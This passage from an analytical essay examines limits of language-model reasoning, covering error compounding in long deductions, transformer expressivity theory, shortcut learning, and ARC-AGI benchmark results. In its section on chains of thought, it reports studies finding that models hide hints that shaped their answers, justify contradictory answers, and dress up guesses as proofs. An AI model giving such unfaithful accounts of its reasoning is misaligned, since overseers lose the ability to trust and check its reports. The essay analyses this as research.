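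A written mathematical proof leaves out most routine steps, so its success may depend on a handful of good ideas. A deep ProLong problem needs only easy steps, but there are thousands of them, and a model can make a mistake at any one. ProofGrid's gap between strict and lenient marking comes closest to measuring this difference, since it shows that a model can have a sound argument and still make mistakes in writing it out. But ProofGrid's proofs are too short to show what happens over thousands of steps. A direct test would give one model both short, difficult proofs and long, easy ones, with the same output limit and no tools, and would count every attempt.

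## Why long deductions go wrong

A long deduction can fail for at least three reasons. There may be no setting of the network's weights that carries out the procedure. Suitable weights may exist, but training may not find them. Or training may find them, and the model may still make occasional errors. The strong claim, that language models cannot deduce in principle, depends on the first reason, but most of the evidence concerns the other two.

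### Errors that add up

As in the Tower of Hanoi, a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, with independent errors that it never corrects, completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Its chance of success falls to *s* after

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. With 99% accuracy per step, the odds are even at about 69 steps. With 99.9% they are even at about 693, and with 99.99% at about 6,931. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible in such a test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

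The same arithmetic may explain part of ProLong's results. A provable query needs every branch of its proof to succeed, so a model that overlooks one fact will answer "unprovable". If a model handled each of the roughly 2,400 rules at depth 22 correctly 99.9% of the time, it would label only 9% of provable queries as provable. On an unprovable query, most mistakes would not change the answer. But the models wrote too little to have worked through every rule, so they may have skipped steps instead.

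Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allow for recovery. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step, and *c* the chance that a step leads from a wrong intermediate result back to the right one. The probability of being right after *n* steps is then

*s*ₙ = (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

which levels off at *c* / (*c* + ε). If ε is 1% and *c* is 0.01%, success falls to about 1%. If *c* is 9%, it never falls below 90%, however long the chain. Dziri and colleagues treat *c* as an upper limit and assume that it is much smaller than ε, because they count only lucky recoveries. That is reasonable for a model that never looks back, but not for one that checks its work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly cope when researchers tamper with their chains of thought, though they reason less efficiently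 afterwards.

Sinha and colleagues found that the assumption of independent errors also fails on a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that chance of a mistake.

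The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. When all of these were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and greater size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors. This can't explain a model's first mistake, though, because until then its history contains no errors.

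Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than continue the pattern. The software also removed their earlier chains of thought from the context, so they handled each turn without them, which may have contributed. Removing the history also helped the ordinary models, while asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

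In a final test, the models had to add many numbers in a single answer. The table gives the most additions each model could do while being right at least 80% of the time, and the accuracy per step that the formula above would require.

| Model | Additions | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

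The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per step, but the last managed only about an eighteenth of the length. Addition is easier than most deduction because a model can add the numbers in any order and in groups. Sinha and colleagues also say their results describe current models, not inherent properties of the architecture.

### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. One pass through the stack produces one token, and the number of layers is the same however many inferences a problem requires.

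*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about a single pass through a transformer. The main result is that a transformer that calculates with about log *n* bits of precision, where *n* is the input length, can in one pass decide only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of successive stages, though the number of gates may grow as a power of *n*. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit that has a fixed number of stages and joins the circuits together.

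*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, add Horn-clause satisfiability to the problems excluded under such conjectures. This problem is close to what ProLong tests and amounts to deciding what follows from rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

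These limits depend on unproved conjectures. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of *n*. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore describes the result on connected points as evidence rather than proof. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a network with enough layers may still be able to solve problems up to a given size in one pass.

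A chain of thought raises the bound because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. How far the bound rises depends on the length of the chain.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
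| A power of *n* | Exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can decide |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and has a fixed amount of memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes a token for each step, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. It can then add up the moves to find the machine's current position and look up the symbol the machine last wrote there.

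None of these theorems proves the strong claim for a model that can write a long enough chain of thought. The limits on a single pass do not apply to such a model, and the results for long chains show that suitable weights exist. Dziri and colleagues' bound does cover long chains, but it assumes that errors persist at some rate and are rarely corrected. The same bound would apply to a person who worked that way.

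The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, precision that grows with the length of the text and, in Merrill and Sabharwal's case, a slightly non-standard network. They don't show that training will produce the right weights, and the chains of steps they rely on can be very long. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about *n*² steps are enough to decide whether a path connects two points, where *n* is the length of the input. For an input of 62,000 tokens, that would be nearly 4 billion steps, although a shorter chain might be enough.

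The theorems explain fewer of the observed failures than one might expect. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without a chain of thought. A fixed number of parallel stages can in theory add numbers, so the failure must come from what these models learned or how reliably they carried it out.

### Shortcuts in the training data

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguished whether a network can represent a reasoning procedure from whether training finds it. Their problems used facts such as "Alice is happy", rules with up to three conditions, and proofs of at most six steps. They first set the weights of BERT, an early language model, by hand so that each layer carried out one round of inference. This model solved every problem with up to ten steps.

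They then trained BERT in the ordinary way, on problems that they generated by two methods. In the first, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the second, they decided which statements would be true, then chose facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any problem of this kind, so a model that has learned the rules of inference should do well on problems from either. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

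| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

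The model had learned statistical cues, including the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so statements in problems with many rules are more likely to be true. A tester can balance the data to remove this cue, but Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once isn't feasible.

This is strong evidence that a high score on one set of problems doesn't show that a model has learned to deduce. It is weaker evidence about current models, because BERT is small and answered in a single pass. ProLong's paired queries also prevent models from using the number of rules as a cue, and the small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained mostly reasoned validly when its answers were right.

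Dziri and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in larger models that wrote out their steps. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen, but failed on larger ones, with or without written steps. Its training data had included the calculations needed for the problems it solved much more often than those for the problems it got wrong. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size it had not seen in training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the written steps.

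Some shortcuts in multiplication are easy to find. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the calculation. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen in training. Their evidence is a correlation, and they couldn't look inside the models to confirm this conclusion.

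### Learning to search

In most deduction problems, several rules apply at each point and only some lead to the conclusion, so a solver has to look ahead. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied this with networks of points joined by one-way links. They gave a model a list of links, a starting point and a goal, and it had to name the next point on a path to the goal. If each link from A to B means "if A, then B", this task is the same as finding the next step of a proof.

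The choice of training problems made a large difference. In randomly generated networks the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these did badly when it had to look further. So the researchers balanced the data to make every distance to the goal equally common and to keep simple cues from helping. A six-layer model trained on 883 million such examples, with up to 41 points each, was nearly perfect.

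The researchers worked out the model's method by altering its internal activity and observing the effect on its answers. For each point, the model stores the set of points that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these sets, so if 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, so a few layers can cover many steps. But a model trained on distances of up to 12 succeeded beyond that only at 13 and 14.

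Training succeeded less often as the networks the models had to search grew. At the largest sizes, almost none of the training runs, each started from different random weights, learned the task. Adding parameters didn't consistently help. Writing out the search as a chain of thought made the task easier to learn with few layers, but the models still struggled on larger networks.

Saparov and colleagues infer that standard training won't produce robust search at any model size. That goes beyond their evidence, since their models were tiny, and they say that much larger models, a gradual increase in difficulty during training, or a different architecture might help. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that transformers can learn to search trees through reinforcement learning. Poor search also can't fully explain failures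 on long deductions, because ProLong's problems never require a choice between rules.

### Attention spread over a long text

The weights that attention gives to the tokens in a text always add up to 1, so a relevant line competes with everything else. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. If one token's score is higher than all the others by *d*, and the other *n* − 1 tokens have equal scores, its weight is

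*e*ᵈ / (*e*ᵈ + *n* − 1)

With *d* = 7.08, the token gets 90% of the attention in a text of 133 tokens, the median length of ProLong's shallowest programs. It gets 31% in a text of 2,604 tokens and 2% in one of 62,000. Keeping it at 90% in the longest text would require a *d* of 13.2. A gap that large is possible, and a real model combines many attention mechanisms, but it has to learn to make sharper distinctions as texts get longer.

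Song and colleagues cite studies that attribute failures on complex tasks to this kind of attention spreading too widely. They also report that earlier information in a text interferes with models' ability to retrieve later updates, far more than it does with people's. Models would be prone to this interference during a long deduction, because the intermediate results keep changing.

By separating text length from depth, ProLong supports the idea that length itself causes errors. It doesn't show that attention is the mechanism, since nobody measured the attention weights in the failed answers. In Sinha and colleagues' test with a corrected history, larger models lost less accuracy by turn 100, so this weakness seems to shrink with model size, at least for fairly short texts. A Qwen model that combines ordinary attention with another mechanism completed more additions than some larger models.

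### Written steps and the computation behind them

A chain of thought can extend a model's computation only if the model uses what it writes. Researchers at Bar-Ilan University compare this to a person at a blackboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can leave only one word each time, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*. The words help the person continue, but they don't record the thinking in between. A model's tokens could likewise be useful without accurately describing how it reached its answer.

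Anthropic tested the accuracy of these accounts in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to TecnoAndroid.

Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The highest rate was 13%, for a model in commercial use, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which count only cases where a hint had an effect. Conmy and colleagues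 also found models using subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a proof.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely reduced the models' scores. Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works with Anthropic, told the magazine that current training is unlikely to encourage faithful chains of thought, according to the university. This is consistent with training that rewards only the final answer.

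An unfaithful chain of thought can still be a valid deduction, but it makes failures harder to diagnose. If a model's chain of thought wrongly lists a premise as missing, the model may have failed to detect the premise, or it may have reached the answer "unprovable" first and generated the reason afterwards.

The evidence that models don't use some of their written steps comes mostly from questions they might be able to answer with little writing. On Sinha and colleagues' addition task, however, DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six additions without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. For tasks of that length, the written tokens clearly contribute to the computation, whether or not they describe it accurately.

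## Learning a rule from a few examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Critics also say that language models need too many examples to learn something new. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from about three examples. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, along with the definition of intelligence behind its unusual design.

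### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Without its averages and weights, his formula gives a system credit for each task equal to

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system eventually does the task. Priors are what it knows about the task at the start, whether from evolution or its programmers. Experience is the relevant information it gets from training and practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what the practice covered. This difficulty is zero if the shortest program that handles the practice cases also handles the test, and close to one if that program is no help.

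Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.2, its credit is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. If the second needs experience of 1.8, its credit is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. Both would get the same test score, because the score measures only skill. Developers can raise a score by building in knowledge or adding training data, but either one makes the denominator larger.

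ARC-AGI reports only the share of puzzles solved, so its scores have this weakness too. Nobody can calculate the formula directly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet instead tried to control the other terms through the puzzles' design. The puzzles require only what he calls Core Knowledge, such as recognising objects, counting and basic geometry, which children usually have by the age of four. Each puzzle also follows a different rule, so in theory nobody can practise for it. The main dispute about recent scores is whether it is still impossible to practise for the puzzles.

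### Solving a task

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the format of ARC tasks. Each task shows at least two pairs of input and output grids, usually about three, followed by one or more test inputs. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test input and has to get every cell of the output grid right.

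Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones, with the inputs above the outputs. The digits stand for colours, with 0 for black and 5 for grey.

```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test
0 2 0         3 0 0         2 0 0         4 0 2
0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0         0 5 0
0 0 0         4 0 0         5 0 3         0 0 5
                            0 0 0         0 3 0

0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0         ?
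0 0 0         3 0 0         2 0 0
0 2 0         4 0 0         5 0 0
                            0 0 3
```

In the first example, coloured cells seem to move to the bottom row. In the second, the 3 stops on top of the 4, so cells seem to fall until something blocks them. In the third, the grey cell stays in mid-air and the 2 lands on it, while the 3 falls to the bottom. So the rule is that every colour except grey falls. In the test, the 4 falls to the bottom of its column, the 3 is already at the bottom of its column, and the 2 drops one row onto a grey cell. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 0 5 2, 0 0 5 and 4 3 0.

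Finding the rule is induction and applying it is deduction, so a solver can fail at either. More than one rule can fit the examples. For instance, a grey cell might stay up only when something lands on it, in which case the upper grey cell in the test would fall. A second attempt lets the solver try a different rule.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy training tasks, 400 harder public ones and two hidden sets of 100 each. One hidden set is fully private and tests programs that run offline. The other is "semi-private", because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, where they could leak.

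Two people who tried the original private tasks solved 97% and 98% of them. A New York University study gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. The average worker solved 77%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. The claim that people score nearly 100% therefore applies to very able individuals, or to groups in which only one member has to solve each task.

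### Programs that search for programs

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks without a language model. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as cropping or recolouring, kept those that turned every example input into the right output, and applied them to the test input. Longer programs are hard to find this way because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. Even so, the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, so brute-force search could solve about half of them.

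Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% on the public tasks, and GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private ones in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score rose only to about 34%.

Language models were more useful as part of a search. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the examples, and asked the model to repair the most promising ones. This solved 43% of the semi-private tasks. The model only had to write one good program per task, because the examples exposed most of the bad ones. A search like this can always score higher with more computation, so a score means little unless the amount of computation is also reported. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would reach 85% if it tried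 about 100 million programs per task.

### Test-time training

Most of the best entries in the 2024 competition used test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples of a single task before the model answers. It works roughly like this:

1. Developers train a language model on many puzzles in the ARC format. One public collection contains 400,000 synthetic ones.
2. For each test task, a program makes variants by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. Eight orientations and ten recolourings turn one task into 80. Each variant still has a consistent rule. If the grids in the example above are on their side, the cells fall sideways.
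3. The program adjusts the model's weights on these variants.
4. The adjusted model predicts the test output directly, without writing a program.

The ARChitects won the competition with 53.5% on the private set. Their method included checking which answers stayed the same when they transformed the puzzle. MindsAI scored 55.5% but couldn't win a prize because it didn't publish its code. Chollet and colleagues report that no system that predicted the output grid directly with fixed weights scored above 11%.

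Test-time training seems to help a model find rules that a program search would find. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) reports that, of the tasks a program-writing model had solved, an earlier model that predicts grids directly solved 42.2%, and 73.5% with the paper's version of test-time training. The paper's full system scored 62.8% on the public tasks but only 47.5% on the semi-private ones. The competition's organisers treat a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, but the paper suggests that the semi-private tasks are of a different kind. The public set has also generally been easier.

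The success of test-time training is strong evidence that a system built on a language model can learn from a few examples of a new puzzle, but weaker evidence about language models in ordinary use, where the weights stay fixed.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks with six attempts per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes this in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) as a real ability to adapt to new tasks. It suggests that earlier models could only retrieve and apply a stored procedure, while o3 could combine pieces of procedures into a new one by searching through possible chains of thought, but it admits that it was speculating about how o3 worked. The foundation credits the new design rather than size, although whether o3 counts as scaling depends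 on how scaling is defined.

OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize didn't test a version without that training. The rules allowed this, since the training tasks exist to teach the format and the necessary concepts, but how much the training affected the score is unknown. OpenAI released a different version in 2025, which scored 53% at medium reasoning effort.

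Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, according to ARC Prize's published token counts, so the more expensive setting cost more because it made more attempts. Estimates of the price vary widely because OpenAI never sold this version. Chollet and colleagues put it at $200 per task for the cheaper setting and $20,000 for the more expensive one. ARC Prize, using a later price list, gives $26 and $4,560. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded a cost of $6,677 for one run on the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize's updated page gives $66,772 for the same run, apparently because that entry still uses an older price.

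Vahdati and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% a year later at $11.64 per task, about 390 times cheaper than o3's more expensive setting. As they partly acknowledge, this comparison overstates the improvement, because most of o3's cost came from making 1,024 parallel attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much as o3's cheaper setting, which cost $26 per task, and scored about 15 points higher.

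ARC Prize puts the cost of having a person solve a task at about $5. That was the bonus it paid for each correct solution when it tested people on ARC-AGI-2, but it also paid them $115 to $150 for attending a 90-minute session. The attendance fees alone come to $7 to $9 for each of the 8,277 test grids they solved. The cheapest good models therefore already compete with people on price, at least if training costs are excluded.

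### Refinement loops and very small networks

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the main idea of the following year. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to revise it, and repeats. Greenblatt's program repair was an early case. Test-time training also uses this loop, but revises weights instead of code. The company Poetiq built a harness that ran Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop, which raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

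Reasoning models may do something similar within their chains of thought. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. But a longer chain doesn't always mean a harder search, because these systems also wrote more when the puzzle didn't require it.

Some of the 2025 entries were not language models. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It starts with a guess at the output grid and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the guess, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights for every puzzle. It looks for the most compact description of the puzzle, on the principle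 that a short description captures the rule. It solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

CompressARC is the clearest case of learning from a few examples, because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. The Tiny Recursive Model also trains on other puzzles, and its recursion may not be what makes it work. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch and got nearly the same score on the public tasks without recursion. The transformer's score fell to 20% when it was trained on each task separately, so much of what it needed came from the other puzzles. The blogger also objects that the Tiny Recursive Model's figure of 7 million parameters leaves out more than 100 million weights that store information about individual puzzles.

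These small networks can't hold a conversation or write a program. Their scores show that nearly half of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks can be solved without language or knowledge of the world, as Chollet intended. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tying intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle risks measuring only an aptitude for that class, and the scores support this objection too.

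### From 3% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles involve several rules at once, rules applied in sequence, or rules that depend on context. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into its matching hole. The designers chose tasks that are hard to solve by brute force. The 2020 winner scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

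The designers tested the candidate tasks on 407 members of the public. They kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so the human score of 100% results from how they chose the tasks. On average, 75% of the attempts at a task succeeded, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person scores 60%. People took an average of 2.7 minutes per task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead reports about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

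The best models made rapid progress:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Highest verified score | 92.5% | – |

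The designers treat scores below 5% as noise, so o3's 3% is not evidence of ability. NVARC's score is on the private set, and competition entries work under much tighter limits. They run offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists their computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. A score of 92.5% is far above the average person's but below the whole panel's, though comparing one model with a panel puts the model at some disadvantage.

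The large drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 was specific to the systems of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored over 96% and 84.6%. Vahdati and colleagues report these figures, which contradict their claim that all types of system score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2. They see the drop as a fundamental limit in combining rules. They also say that the leading models narrowed the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more, but Deep Think's cost per task only about doubled, from $7.17 to $13.62.

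### Practice, perception and new puzzles

Chollet and colleagues question the later scores, arguing in the 2025 competition report that models can now overfit to the test even if they have never seen a hidden puzzle. If the public and hidden puzzles are very similar, training on enough puzzles like the public ones prepares a model well for the hidden ones. The researchers call this knowledge-dependent overfitting.

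Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave it grids as lists of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that its training included ARC material, which has been on the internet since 2019. But knowing the colour code doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. The researchers say they can't measure how much the exposure helped, or tell whether Google intended it.

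The competition entries provide better evidence that practice matters, because their developers describe their methods. NVARC relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of them. Under Chollet's formula, such a system has a lot of experience before it sees the three examples, so its score overstates its efficiency. The blogger mvakde suspects that the same is true of the commercial models, because versions without a reasoning mode have stayed in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. But those versions would also score poorly if the puzzles simply require long reasoning. Since companies don't publish their training data, we can't rule out either explanation.

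Repeated scoring can also leak information about the hidden tasks. By the end of 2024, competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and each score revealed a little about them. ARC-AGI-2 reduces this risk by using one hidden set for scores during a competition and another for the final result.

Chollet and colleagues go too far when they say that human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in the way that models' reasoning is. People also reason better about familiar things. For example, they do better on Wason's card task when it is about drinking ages. The difference between people and models is probably one of degree.

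Another argument is that ARC is largely a test of vision. Keya Hu and colleagues make it in *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*, one of the papers honoured in the 2025 competition. People see the grids as pictures, while a language model usually reads them as rows of digits. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 30 numbers apart in the text. In the falling-cells example, a person sees at once what is under each cell, but a model has to count to find out.

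The experiments by mvakde support part of this argument. When the small transformer received each cell's position in a single line instead of in a grid, its score fell from 44% to 24%. Some early language models may therefore have failed because they didn't perceive the layout, not because they couldn't find the rule, in which case the low scores understated their ability to learn from examples. This doesn't cast doubt on the later successes, because models that read the grids as numbers now solve most of the puzzles.

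The best reply to the charge of overfitting is that the hidden tasks are still new to the model. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues compared all the tasks that had passed their tests and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve two. If the hidden rules don't occur in its training data, a model can't retrieve a complete solution. It has to at least recognise familiar elements and combine them to fit the three examples. They concede this when they credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

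The high scores are good evidence against the strong claim that examples in a prompt only help a model recognise tasks it already knows. That claim holds only if "solving ARC puzzles" counts as one task, in which case a person who has done a few of them isn't learning anything new either. But the scores are weak evidence of how quickly a model would learn a kind of puzzle missing from its training. Testing that requires a different format, such as the interactive games ARC Prize introduced in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3.

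## Learning from a text, a demonstration or experience

An ARC puzzle gives the solver about three examples, whereas a new employee gets a manual, a colleague to watch and weeks of practice. Researchers have tried teaching language models in all of these ways, usually by putting the material in the prompt and leaving the model's weights fixed.

### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation in its short sequences of characters. The models' best scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 for translation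 into Kalamang. One person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

A year later, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences and their translations from its explanations of grammar. Nearly all the improvement came from the examples. A small translation model trained on translated sentences did about as well as a language model with the book. Information about the grammar did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

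The models had still learned something, since their training data contained almost no Kalamang. But they learned mainly from examples, so the test is weak evidence that a model can read a rule and apply it, as most manuals require.

### New rules and invented facts

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Specialists wrote 500 texts containing information that models are unlikely to know, such as the laws of an invented country or the rules of a new game. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these texts. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

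When given the texts, GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. All ten date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

In one task, the text is a manual for controlling delivery drones. A user wants hazardous goods delivered urgently in gusty wind and demands a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the manual has no such command and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four marking criteria, so it failed the task.

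This strict marking may make the answers seem worse than they are. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them. Small error rates compound, as they do over the steps of a long deduction. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how often a careful reader would meet every criterion.

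GPT-5.1's most common error was misusing information from the text, which it did in 61.5% of its failures. It ignored relevant information in 55.3% and broke formatting instructions in 35.3%, and some answers had more than one of these errors. The better models ignored the text less often than the weaker ones but misused it about as often. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Models scored about six points lower when they had to discover a law in data or work within a simulated environment than when the text stated the rules.

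Unfair grading criteria don't explain the low scores. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of the criteria it examined to the task or the text, and finds only 0.4% that a reader couldn't derive from them. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models use such texts worked little better than putting the whole text in the prompt.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

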